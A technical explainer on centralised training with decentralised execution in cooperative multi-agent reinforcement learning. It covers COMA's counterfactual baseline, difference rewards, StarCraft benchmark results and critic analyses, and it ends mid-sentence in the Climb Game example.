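# Centralised training with decentralised execution in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: what shared value functions provide and what they cost

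## Background: agents that train together and act apart

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time and share the same reward. Once deployed, each agent usually has to act on its own observations alone, but training often takes place in a simulator or laboratory where the designer has access to everything. In centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), training can therefore use the whole team's information, but each learned policy acts only on one agent's own observations.

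*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) turned small battles in the video game StarCraft II into a benchmark called SMAC. In one scenario, five marines, each controlled by a separate agent, fight six enemy marines that follow the game's built-in script. Each agent observes the distance, position, health and type of the units within a radius of nine around its marine, but can shoot only within a radius of six. Neither dead teammates nor those outside the observation radius appear, so the agent cannot tell them apart. The team shares a single reward, for which *Shapley Machine* (2025) gives the usual figures: points in proportion to the damage dealt, 10 more for each enemy defeated and 200 for victory, all rescaled so that a perfect battle earns 20. To play well, the marines must shoot at one enemy together until it dies, without wasting fire on a target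 that is about to die anyway. An agent cannot tell from the team's reward alone whether its own shots helped. During training, however, the simulator also supplies a global state that covers every unit on the map.

### The model and its vocabulary

The standard model for such problems is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it with nine components. Four are sets: the $n$ agents ($\mathbb{I}$), the environment's states ($\mathbb{S}$), and each agent $i$'s possible actions ($\mathbb{A}_i$) and observations ($\mathbb{O}_i$). The others are three functions, $T$, $R$ and $O$, and two numbers, $\mathcal{H}$ and $\gamma$. At each step, every agent picks an action $a_i$ without knowing the others' choices, and these actions form the joint action $\mathbf{a}$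 (bold letters stand for the whole team). The environment moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ with probability $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$, the team receives a single reward $R(s,\mathbf{a})$, and each agent receives its own observation, with probabilities given by $O$. The horizon $\mathcal{H}$ is the number of steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

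No agent observes $s$ directly, so it helps to remember past actions and observations. An agent's history $h_i$ is the sequence of its own past actions and observations, and the joint history $\mathbf{h}$ is the set of all agents' histories. How much memory helps varies considerably between tasks. Samvelyan and colleagues found that agents without memory did well enough in one easy SMAC scenario, but that memory was crucial in a harder one, where three units must lead five enemies around the map while staying out of reach.

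A policy $\pi_i(a_i|h_i)$ gives the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ after history $h_i$. The team's joint policy is the product

$$\pi(\mathbf{a}|\mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i} \pi_i(a_i|h_i),$$

which is decentralised execution in one line: given the histories, each agent rolls its own dice, and no factor contains anyone else's history.

The return is the discounted sum of the rewards still to come, and two value functions average it:

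$$G_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\mathcal{H}-1}\gamma^{k-t}r_k,\qquad V^{\pi}(\mathbf{h})=\mathbb{E}[G_t\,|\,\mathbf{h}],\qquad Q^{\pi}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})=\mathbb{E}[G_t\,|\,\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}].$$

$V$ is the return the team can expect from here if it keeps its present policies. $Q$ is the return it can expect if it takes joint action $\mathbf{a}$ now and follows those policies afterwards. Both average over the hidden states that fit the joint history, chance in the environment, and everything the agents may do later. The advantage is the difference between them, $A(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})=Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})-V(\mathbf{h})$. If the marines can expect 12 points and a particular volley raises that to 14, the volley has an advantage of 2.

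Policy gradient methods improve a policy by small steps in its parameters. Write $\psi_i$ for the weights of agent $i$'s policy network and $J$ for the expected return from the start of an episode. Then, apart from a discount term that most implementations drop,

$$\nabla_{\psi_i}J=\mathbb{E}\left[\,Q^{\pi}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\,\nabla_{\psi_i}\log\pi_i(a_i|h_i)\right].$$

The second factor is the direction in which to change the weights if action $a_i$ is to become more probable, and the first is how hard to push. The oldest method of this type, REINFORCE, puts the observed return $G_t$ in place of $Q$. That is correct on average, but very noisy. A baseline $b$ reduces the noise: the method pushes in proportion to $G_t-b$ instead. Suppose two actions lead to returns of 101 and 99. Without a baseline both get a strong push upwards, and only the small difference between the pushes carries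 information; with a baseline of 100 the pushes are $+1$ and $-1$. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the agent's own action, because

$$\sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i|h_i)\,b\,\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i|h_i)=b\,\nabla\sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i|h_i)=b\,\nabla 1=0 .$$

The usual baseline is an estimate of $V$. A value function that the team learns to evaluate its actions is called a critic, and the policy being evaluated is called the actor. With a learned critic $\hat V$, the actor can learn before the battle ends, because $r_t+\gamma\hat V(\mathbf{h}_{t+1})-\hat V(\mathbf{h}_t)$ is a one-step sample of the advantage. A decentralised critic takes only one agent's history and action as input, whereas a centralised critic takes the joint history, the joint action or the hidden state. The actor's input is $h_i$ in either case. Because the team discards the critic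 after training, the critic can use information that no agent will have during execution.

### One controller, or many separate learners

The most direct way to coordinate a team would be to treat it as one large agent, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If $n$ agents have $|\mathbb{A}|$ actions each, the team has $|\mathbb{A}|^n$ joint actions. A living marine in the five-against-six battle has up to eleven actions (four moves, a stop and six possible targets), so the team has up to $11^5=161{,}051$ joint actions. In SMAC's largest marine battle, 27 against 30, the same calculation gives $35^{27}$, or about $5\times10^{41}$. A single controller can still work with a large action space. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the full game of StarCraft II, ran all its units from one central agent, and Amato notes that it handled the action space by choosing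 the parts of an action one after another.

Communication is often the harder obstacle to central control, because a controller needs every agent's observation at every step and has to send orders back in time. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011; first published in 2008) lists problems where this is impractical or impossible: rovers exploring Mars, rescue teams in a disaster, and network routers that exchange information only with their neighbours. These agents have no common signal on which to base their choices.

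Separate action also makes the best plan harder to find, even for a planner who knows the model completely. Suppose two agents each have two actions and two possible observations. Over four steps, an agent can have seen $1+2+4+8=15$ different observation histories, which gives it $2^{15}=32{,}768$ deterministic policies and gives the pair about a billion joint policies. A fifth step raises the number of joint policies to roughly $4.6\times10^{18}$. Solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP optimally is NEXP-complete, which in practice means doubly exponential effort in the worst case, compared with exponential effort for the same problem under a single controller.

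At the other extreme, each agent can run an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treat its teammates as part of the environment. This takes little computation and sometimes works well, but it has two problems.

One is non-stationarity, the shifting of each agent's effective environment as its teammates keep learning. Early in training a marine that advances may die because its teammates have scattered. A few thousand battles later they fire together, and the same advance wins. The marine's observation and action are the same in both cases, while the value of the action has changed. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, put the point as an inequality. For an agent that takes account of its own action only,

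$$P(s'|s,a_i,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)\neq P(s'|s,a_i,\pi'_1,\dots,\pi'_n)$$

in general, when the policies change from $\pi$ to $\pi'$. Old experience then misleads, which is awkward for algorithms that store it and learn from it repeatedly. Given all the actions, on the other hand, $P(s'|s,a_1,\dots,a_n)$ is the same whatever policies produced them. Lowe and colleagues took this as a main reason for a critic that takes in every agent's action, although the long-run value that such a critic estimates still moves as the policies do.

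The other difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent's action contributed to a reward that the whole team receives. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) gives the example of two foragers who share a reward of 1 for every item that either collects. If one forager sees an item and walks away from it just as the other collects an item elsewhere, the first is rewarded too and learns to walk away from items.

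The signal weakens quickly as the number of agents grows. Lowe and colleagues show this with $n$ agents who each choose between two actions with equal probability. The chance that a single sample moves the policies in the right direction shrinks in proportion to $0.5^n$. The reason is clearest when the team gets a reward of 1 if everyone picks the first action and 0 otherwise. Only the rewarded outcome provides a learning signal, and it occurs on average once in $2^n$ tries, which is one in 32 for five agents and one in about 134 million for 27. Lowe and colleagues state the result for a team rewarded for any unanimous choice, but at even odds the contributions from the two unanimous choices cancel and the true gradient is zero, so the argument requires the reward to single out one of them. The example is extreme, since most team rewards give partial credit, as SMAC's does for damage.

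### Three regimes and the history of the middle one

Researchers classify methods by when agents can pool their information. In centralised training and execution, they can do so throughout, so each action can depend on every agent's history. In decentralised training and execution, they never can, so each agent learns from its own history, its own actions and the common reward. This is the only option when agents must learn while deployed, without a prior training phase. Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) lets agents pool information during a separate training phase, usually in a simulator, and then each agent acts on its own history alone.

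The boundary is less sharp than the names suggest. Amato (2024) notes in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that CTDE has no formal definition, and uses the term for any method that relies on information or coordination during learning that is unavailable during execution. Under this broad definition, even agents that only agree on a set of random seeds before learning are a borderline case.

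The idea is older than its use in machine learning. Amato traces it to the theory of team decisions in the 1950s and 1960s, where it was natural to work out a solution for the whole team and then give each member a part. In 2008, Oliehoek and colleagues described the same approach for Dec-POMDPs. A planner that knows the transition and reward functions from the start computes the joint policy off-line and distributes it to the agents, which carry it out. The planner does not learn from experience. Kraemer and Banerjee brought the approach to reinforcement learning in 2016 and called it rehearsal, a phase in which agents may use information that they will lack during execution. Maisonhaute and colleagues call this the first instance of CTDE, while Samvelyan and colleagues credit both it and the 2008 article, a difference that depends only on whether planning counts as training.

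Deep learning researchers took up the scheme at about the same time. Foerster and colleagues used it in 2016 to train networks to communicate, and in 2017 Lowe and colleagues published MADDPG, an actor-critic method with a centralised critic for each agent. One of their tests had a speaker, who knows which of three coloured landmarks is the target, and a listener, who can move but does not know the target. If the speaker names the right colour but the listener goes the wrong way, both are penalised, which discourages the speaker from naming the right colour. With MADDPG, the listener reached the target in 84.0% of trials. With DDPG, the single-agent algorithm on which MADDPG builds, it did so in 32.0%, and it tended to ignore the speaker and settle in the middle of the landmarks. This comparison involves a team of only two agents. Lowe and colleagues also report that older policy gradient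 methods could learn the task when the starting positions were fixed and evenly spaced.

MADDPG uses an actor-critic design because Q-learning, the other standard approach, has no separate actor. A Q-learning agent takes the action with the highest $Q$, so it needs all of $Q$'s inputs whenever it acts. If it sees only its own history, it cannot use a $Q$ that depends on the joint history. The field has two main families of methods that avoid this problem. Centralised-critic methods use the critic only in training and keep the actor for execution. They include MADDPG and COMA, which appeared at about the same time; COMA adds a baseline that estimates what would have happened had one agent acted differently. Factored-value methods keep Q-learning but build the team's value out of individual values, each of which depends on one agent's history alone. The best known is QMIX, the subject of *Monotonic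 Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Centralised critics and factored team values are both shared value functions, meaning estimates of the team's future reward that draw on more than one agent's information and are used only in training.

### Shared rewards, shared weights, shared values and messages

Four things in this field have similar names and are easily confused. Maisonhaute and colleagues complain that papers tend to present whole algorithms without stating the separate choices inside them, which makes it hard to know what caused a result.

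A shared reward is part of the task and doesn't determine how the agents learn. Five marines with one reward can train entirely independently, while MADDPG gives centralised critics even to agents whose rewards conflict. The reward does determine what counts as good behaviour. If the two foragers share their reward and receive a small penalty for each step, they do best to divide the items between them. If each is rewarded for its own harvest, one can do better by first collecting the items nearest the other, even though collecting all the items then takes longer.

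Parameter sharing means that several agents use one network's weights. They can still behave differently because each agent inputs its own history, and designers often add an index that identifies the agent. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe the technique as restricted to agents of the same kind, but Amato points to later work that extends it to agents with different actions and observations. Amato classes parameter sharing as a form of CTDE because the agents must pool their weights while they learn. However, sharing parameters is different from sharing a value function. Five marines can use identical critic weights and still have decentralised critics if each critic's input is one marine's history. The "independent" learners in published comparisons often share their weights. When they do, the comparison tests what a centralised critic adds to a team that already has some centralised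 training.

CTDE allows agents to communicate during execution but does not require it. During a battle, a marine receives nothing from the centralised critic. Agents may have a channel, as the speaker and listener do. The message is then an action of one agent and an observation of the other, so the Dec-POMDP still covers the exchange. Oliehoek and colleagues note that the model can also penalise messages, and that an infinite penalty is equivalent to no communication.

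### The test environments

SMAC has fourteen scenarios, with teams of two to 27 agents, and its main score is the share of battles won. It became the most popular test of CTDE methods. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, trained policies that received only the time step and the agent's identity, with no view of the battle. In several scenarios these blind policies won as often as ordinary ones, and they failed to learn anything good in only four of the fourteen, including five marines against six. Since SMAC battles always begin with the same units in the same positions, a team can largely replay a memorised sequence. A high win rate is therefore weak evidence that agents have learned to cope with partial information. SMACv2 randomises the units and starting positions to prevent this, but the original is still used, for example in *Shapley Machine*, which reports results on four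 of its scenarios.

The particle world, in which Lowe and colleagues tested MADDPG, is a two-dimensional, continuous space with a few moving agents and fixed landmarks. Its tasks include the speaker-and-listener task and cooperative navigation, in which agents must together cover all the landmarks without colliding. The tasks are small and quick to run, which makes them convenient for isolating a single mechanism.

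Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who can see each other's cards but not their own. The team tries to play the cards of each colour in ascending order, and the rules limit the hints that players may give. A good player therefore has to infer meaning from a teammate's choice of hint or play, and that meaning depends on conventions the two share.

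## COMA: crediting each agent by a counterfactual baseline

Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA) assigns credit to each agent by comparing the value of what the team did with the value expected had that agent chosen differently. This comparison comes from research on difference rewards, which is older than deep reinforcement learning.

### Difference rewards

In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), Wolpert and Tumer asked how to choose a payoff for each member of a large system so that the whole system does well when every member pursues its own payoff. They wanted each agent's payoff to be aligned with the team's reward, so that any change of action that raises the payoff also raises the reward. They also wanted a good signal-to-noise ratio, so that the payoff depends mostly on the agent's own action. The team reward itself is perfectly aligned but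 noisy, and the noise grows with the size of the team. Wolpert and Tumer compare it to stock options, which work better in a small company than in a large one, where employees can hardly see how their work affects the share price.

A difference reward keeps the alignment and removes much of the noise:

$$D_i = r(s,\mathbf{a}) - r(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i},c_i)).$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ denotes the actions of all agents except $i$, and $c_i$ is a default action, such as holding fire. If a volley earned the team 10 points and would have earned 4 had marine 1 held fire, $D_1$ is 6. The subtracted term does not depend on marine 1's action, so changing that action changes $D_1$ and the team reward by the same amount. Much of the teammates' contribution appears in both terms and cancels.

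The gain from difference rewards can be large. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* (Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, 2003), twenty agents, one per item, tried to pack their items into as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents that learned from difference rewards filled 3.32 bins on average, compared with 7.84 for agents that learned from the team reward.

The reward $r(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i},c_i))$ is hard to obtain because the agents never took that joint action. The designer needs either the full reward function or a simulator that can return to state $s$ and replay the step with one action changed, once for every agent. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that StarCraft cannot easily be reset in this way.

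The designer must also pick the default action. Every choice preserves the alignment, but some leave more noise than others. In another experiment by Wolpert and colleagues, 100 agents each chose three of four music formats. A default of choosing all four gave better results than the more natural default of choosing none, which amounts to removing the agent.

Wolpert and Tumer avoided the choice with the aristocrat utility, which subtracts the average reward over all the agent's possible actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* (2003), Tumer and Wolpert tested it on up to 1,000 agents that had to select a set of inaccurate devices whose errors cancel out. Of the methods they compared, only the aristocrat utility made good use of the extra devices in larger collections. However, the aristocrat utility is circular,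 because an agent that learns from it changes its own action probabilities, and the payoff is then no longer right for its new behaviour.

### From difference rewards to COMA

Foerster and colleagues changed the difference reward in two ways. They replaced the reward $r$ with the output of a learned centralised critic $Q$, which needs no replay and also covers the later consequences of an action. And they replaced the default action with the average over the agent's current policy, as in the aristocrat utility. The result is a separate advantage for each agent:

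$$A_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'_i}\pi_i(a'_i|h_i)\,Q(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i},a'_i)).$$

The sum is the counterfactual baseline. It holds the teammates' actions fixed and averages over what agent $i$ might have done.

In a two-agent example, each agent fires or holds with probability 1/2. The critic's values are 10 if both fire, 6 if only agent 1 fires, 4 if only agent 2 fires and 0 if neither does, so the state value $V$ is their average, 5. If both fire, agent 1's baseline is the average over its own two actions with agent 2's shot kept fixed, $(10+4)/2=7$, so its advantage is $10-7=3$. If only agent 1 fires, its baseline is $(6+0)/2=3$ and its advantage is $6-3=3$.

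| Joint action | $Q$ | $Q-V$, the same for both agents | Agent 1's counterfactual advantage | Agent 2's counterfactual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fire | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Only agent 1 fires | 6 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Only agent 2 fires | 4 | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| Neither fires | 0 | −5 | −3 | −2 |

With the state value as the baseline, agent 1's shot is credited with 5 or 1, depending on what agent 2 does. When only agent 1 fires, the update makes agent 2 slightly more likely to hold again, although firing would have raised the value by 4.

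With even odds, the derivative of $\log\pi_1$ with respect to agent 1's score for firing (its network's output before conversion to probabilities) is $+1/2$ when it fires and $-1/2$ when it holds. The gradient estimate for this score averages 1.5 towards firing under all three schemes, but its variance is 7.25 with no baseline, 1 with $V$ and 0 with COMA's baseline.

The example is unusually simple because the values of the two shots add. If firing together were worth 14 instead of 10, agent 1's advantage for firing would be 5 when agent 2 fires and 3 when it holds. The baseline removes what a teammate contributes by itself, but not the interaction between the two agents' actions.

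### Why the baseline does no harm, and how to compute it cheaply

COMA's baseline $b_i$ depends on the state, the teammates' actions and agent $i$'s policy, but not on the action that agent $i$ drew, so it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Given the histories, each agent draws its action independently, so for every combination of teammates' actions, the baseline's contribution averaged over agent $i$'s actions is $b_i\,\nabla 1=0$. COMA therefore also avoids the circularity in the aristocrat utility. The baseline changes whenever the policy does, but its expected contribution to the gradient remains zero, so the agents keep optimising the same objective.

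The argument holds for any $b_i$ of this form, including one from a badly trained critic. Errors in the critic therefore bias the gradient only through the first term, $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$. Foerster and colleagues also prove that COMA converges to a local optimum under the usual conditions for actor-critic methods, though the proof can fail when the critic is given a state that the agents cannot observe.

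COMA's critic takes the state, the identity of agent $i$ and the teammates' actions as input, and outputs one value for each of agent $i$'s own actions. A naive critic would need one output for every joint action, $|\mathbb{A}|^n$ in all. For five marines with eleven actions each, that is 161,051 outputs, compared with 11 for COMA. A single pass through the network gives the value of the action taken and all the values needed for the baseline, which is their average weighted by the policy's probabilities. All agents share the network, so one batch covers the team. The input size grows only linearly with the number of agents.

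### The 2017 StarCraft experiments

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the original StarCraft, before SMAC existed. In each battle, both sides had the same units: three marines (3m), five marines (5m), five flying wraiths (5w), or two dragoons and three zealots (2d_3z). The agents could see only as far as a ranged unit can shoot. The researchers ran 35 independent trials of each method on each map and measured the share of battles won.

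"Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients" also compared COMA with four simpler methods to find out which part of COMA mattered. Two used independent critics that each received only one agent's information, with one method estimating $V$ and the other $Q$. "Central V" used a centralised critic of the state alone and took the one-step error in its predictions as the advantage. "Central QV" learned both $Q$ and $V$ centrally and used $Q-V$ as the advantage, so it differed from COMA only in the baseline. For comparison, a hand-coded rule had the units run forward until in range and then attack one enemy at a time until it died.

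| Mean win rate (%) | 3m | 5m | 5w | 2d_3z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded rule | 35 | 66 | 70 | 63 |
| Independent V | 47 | 63 | 18 | 27 |
| Independent Q | 56 | 58 | 57 | 19 |
| Central V | 83 | 67 | 65 | 36 |
| Central QV | 83 | 71 | 76 | 39 |
| COMA | 87 | 81 | 82 | 47 |

COMA had the best average of the learned methods on every map. The counterfactual baseline added 4 to 10 points over central QV, though on 3m their 95% confidence intervals overlap. Centralising the critic made a bigger difference, with central QV beating the independent $Q$ critic by 13 to 27 points. Part of that gap may come from the network architecture, since the independent critics shared their lower layers with the actor and the centralised ones did not. Learning $Q$ in addition to $V$, without the counterfactual baseline, added nothing on 3m and 11 points on 5w.

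On 2d_3z, the hand-coded rule won 63% of battles and COMA won 47%. COMA's best run reached 65%, while the best published central controller, which could see the whole map and use more powerful commands, won 90%. Foerster and colleagues tuned their settings on 5m and reused them on the other maps, which may have lowered COMA's win rates there. They found that the main obstacle to larger teams was exploring to find good joint behaviour, rather than the centralised critic. A baseline cannot help with exploration, because it only improves the learning signal from actions the agents already try.

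### A weaker record in later benchmarks

A later benchmark did not reproduce COMA's lead over simpler critics. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks. These included MAA2C, which is essentially the central V method that COMA had beaten in 2017. MAA2C scored higher than COMA on all 19 tasks outside the six small matrix games, and its counterpart with decentralised critics did so on 18.

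COMA scored far below MAA2C on some tasks. In a simulated warehouse where four robots earn a reward only for completed deliveries, COMA scored 1.16 and MAA2C 32.50. In the speaker-and-listener task, where scores are negative and closer to zero is better, COMA scored −30.40 and MAA2C −10.71. COMA was competitive on only one task, a SMAC battle. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately in each environment, so a failure to tune COMA is unlikely to explain its low scores.

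*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes COMA as very influential but not widely used, because newer methods tend to outperform it. It remains a common point of comparison, and *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) includes it among eleven algorithms.

Papoudakis and colleagues report that COMA suffered from very high variance in the counterfactual advantage, which was meant to reduce variance. One possible reason is that the critic network has to learn the action values, whereas the two-agent example assumed that all four were known. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, argue that learning them becomes hard with more than a few agents, because $Q$ depends on the joint action and the critic learns partly from its own estimates, which keep changing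 during training.

Their alternative, Dr.Reinforce, computes the aristocrat utility directly from the reward function at each step and adds up the results over the episode. If the reward function is unknown, a network learns it, which is an ordinary regression problem with fixed targets. Castellini and colleagues report that the method can significantly outperform other multi-agent policy gradients, particularly with more agents.

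Dr.Reinforce misses some of the credit that COMA assigns. The terms it subtracts for later steps depend on later states, which the agent's present action helps to determine, so they can change the expected gradient, although Castellini and colleagues present them as a baseline that does not. Suppose an agent's first move decides whether the team enters a room where every action earns 10 or one where every action earns 0. All actions inside either room are equal, so every difference reward is zero and the agent learns nothing about its first move. A correct $Q$ would credit that move because it accounts for where an action leads, but this also makes $Q$ harder to learn.

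### The baseline with the least variance

Even a perfect critic leaves COMA with some noise. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, assumed exact critic values and asked how much variance remains. A centralised critic without a baseline passes the noise from teammates' exploration on to each agent, and their bound on this extra variance grows linearly with the number of teammates. With COMA's baseline, the bound becomes

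$$\frac{(\epsilon_i B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2},$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the largest size of agent $i$'s counterfactual advantage and $B_i$ the largest size of $\nabla\log\pi_i$. The number of agents has dropped out. What remains comes from the agent's own random choices, and it can be large if a single action can rescue or ruin the team's effort.

The two-agent example did not show this noise because both actions were equally likely. When agent 2 fires, the values for agent 1 are 10 for firing and 4 for holding. If agent 1 fires with probability 0.9, COMA's baseline is $0.9\times10+0.1\times4=9.4$. The derivative of $\log\pi_1$ with respect to the score for firing is 0.1 when agent 1 fires and −0.9 when it holds. The push towards firing is therefore $(10-9.4)\times0.1=0.06$ when it fires and $(4-9.4)\times(-0.9)=4.86$ when it holds. The average is correct, at 0.54, but most of it comes from holding,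 which happens only one time in ten. A baseline of 4.6 would give a push of exactly 0.54 in both cases.

Kuba and colleagues derive the best baseline in general. The variance of agent $i$'s gradient depends on $b$ only through $\mathbb{E}[(Q-b)^2\,\|\nabla\log\pi_i\|^2]$, where the average is over the agent's own action. This is a quadratic in $b$, and its minimum is at

$$b^*(s,\mathbf{a}_{-i})=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{a_i}\left[Q(s,\mathbf{a})\,\|\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i|h_i)\|^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{a_i}\left[\|\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i|h_i)\|^2\right]}.$$

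COMA weights each action's value by its probability, whereas $b^*$ also weights it by how strongly that action would move the policy, which is greatest for unlikely actions. With two actions, this swaps the weights, so $b^* = 0.1\times10+0.9\times4 = 4.6$. The two baselines are equal when both actions are equally likely.

In practice the gradient covers thousands of network weights, so Kuba and colleagues take it with respect to the policy's output scores, one per action. In their example, an agent has three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and values 2, 1 and 100. COMA's baseline is 11.7 and the optimal baseline is about 43.7. Using the optimal baseline lowers the variance from 1,015 to 673, but some noise remains when there are more than two actions.

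They then added the optimal baseline to COMA on three easy SMAC maps, where it gave steadier training and higher rewards. COMA performs badly on the hard maps, so there they added the baseline to multi-agent PPO instead, a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update. In one battle the optimal baseline raised PPO's win rate from zero to 90%. The zero is somewhat misleading, because both versions ran without PPO's usual advantage estimator, which works from $V$. The researchers left it out to make the comparison fair, since the optimal baseline needs a critic that estimates $Q$. The result shows that the baseline can matter a great deal for methods with a $Q$ critic, but not that such methods beat ordinary PPO.

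### Credit that spreads over a graph

Even a critic whose input grows linearly with the number of agents becomes unwieldy for a team of thousands. In many large systems, however, each agent directly affects only a few neighbours, a structure that COMA ignores. Rashwan, Briggs and colleagues (2026) use this structure to assign credit in *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They assume a known, fixed graph of who influences whom, and a team reward that is the average of local rewards, one per agent.

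One could credit each agent with every later reward that it might have influenced. But influence spreads to neighbours of neighbours, so the number of such rewards can grow exponentially with time, and the estimates become very noisy. Rashwan and colleagues define a diffusion value function instead, with one component per agent:

$$V_D(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\Gamma^{\,t+1}R^t\,\Big|\,s\right],\qquad \Gamma=\gamma\,\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{D}^{-1}.$$

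$R^t$ is the list of local rewards at step $t$, $\mathbf{G}$ is the table of connections in the graph, and $\mathbf{D}$ holds the number of agents that influence each agent, itself included. Multiplying by $\Gamma$ discounts each local reward by $\gamma$ and splits it evenly among the agents that influence the place where it arose. Rewards further in the future are split more times.

Suppose three agents stand in a line, each influencing itself and its direct neighbours, and agent 3 receives a local reward of 12. Ignoring the discount, if the reward arrives immediately, agents 2 and 3 are credited with 6 each and agent 1 with nothing. If it arrives one step later, the credit is split a second time, and agents 1, 2 and 3 get 2, 5 and 5. Agent 1 now gets a share because its influence has had time to reach agent 3 through agent 2. The credits add up to 12 in both cases, which is why the average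 of the components always equals the team's ordinary discounted value.

Rashwan and colleagues used the same kind of actor to compare critics in a firefighting task, where teams try to keep fires from spreading between houses. The average fire level was 2.983 with a global critic, 2.964 when each agent's critic counted only that agent's local reward, 2.713 when it also counted the rewards of direct neighbours, and 2.637 with the diffusion value function. Most of the improvement came from including direct neighbours' rewards. In a graph-colouring task, policies trained on graphs of 5,000 nodes still outperformed the alternatives on graphs of 10,000.

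COMA estimates the effect of an agent's action from a single team reward, whereas the diffusion value function needs separate local rewards and divides them by distance on the graph, whether or not a particular neighbour did anything useful. It also changes what each agent optimises, which a baseline never does. The team's value rises if every component rises, but an agent that improves only its own component may not raise the team's value, and the method gives little weight to effects on distant agents. Rashwan and colleagues expect the diffusion value function to approximate the counterfactual advantage better than global or purely local values do, but they did not include COMA in their comparison.

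## The Climb Game: what a centralised critic changes in the gradient

COMA adds a special baseline to a centralised critic, but many researchers expected the centralised critic alone to help. Lowe and colleagues suggested that a critic with more information would make coordinated behaviour easier to learn, and later papers added that it would reduce variance or stabilise training. These claims rested mostly on intuition. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) analysed how the policy gradient changes when only the critic's inputs change. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues extended the analysis in a 2023 journal article, *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

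The two learners compared here have the same kind of actor but different critics. One has a decentralised critic $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$ for each agent, and the other has a centralised critic $Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})$. Both critics take histories as input, because a critic that sees the hidden state raises a separate problem of bias.

### The same gradient on average

The analysis assumes that each critic is exact, meaning it outputs the true expected return under the team's current policies. Lyu and colleagues call this unrealistic, since in practice the policies change before the critics have adjusted to them. Proofs about actor-critic methods often make the same assumption, and here it separates the effect of a critic's inputs from the difficulty of training the critic.

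With exact critics, the decentralised value is an average of the centralised one:

$$Q_i(h_i,a_i)=\mathbb{E}\left[Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\,|\,h_i,a_i\right].$$

The average is over the histories that agent $i$'s teammates may have had, given agent $i$'s own history, and the actions their policies choose after those histories. Both sides equal the team's expected return given what agent $i$ has seen and done, but the right-hand side is calculated by taking the expected return in each case and then averaging.

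The first theorem follows in two steps. Agent $i$'s gradient with the centralised critic is the average of $Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\,\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i|h_i)$. Take this average first over everything agent $i$ cannot see, with $h_i$ and $a_i$ fixed, and then over $h_i$ and $a_i$. The factor $\nabla\log\pi_i$ depends only on $h_i$ and $a_i$, so it moves outside the inner average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\nabla\log\pi_i\right]=\mathbb{E}_{h_i,a_i}\Big[\mathbb{E}\left[Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})|h_i,a_i\right]\nabla\log\pi_i\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{h_i,a_i}\left[Q_i(h_i,a_i)\nabla\log\pi_i\right].$$

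The two critics therefore push each actor in the same direction on average. Whatever depends on the teammates' histories averages out, so a centralised critic will not lead the actors towards a plan that only a central controller could carry out. It also cannot lead them to better coordination than decentralised critics would.

### Why both critics miss the best action

The Climb Game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998, shows what this means for coordination. Two agents each choose one of three actions, once, and share the payoff:

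| | Agent 1: first action | Agent 1: second action | Agent 1: third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2: first action | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2: second action | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2: third action | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose both agents start by choosing at random. A decentralised critic then gives agent 1's actions the values

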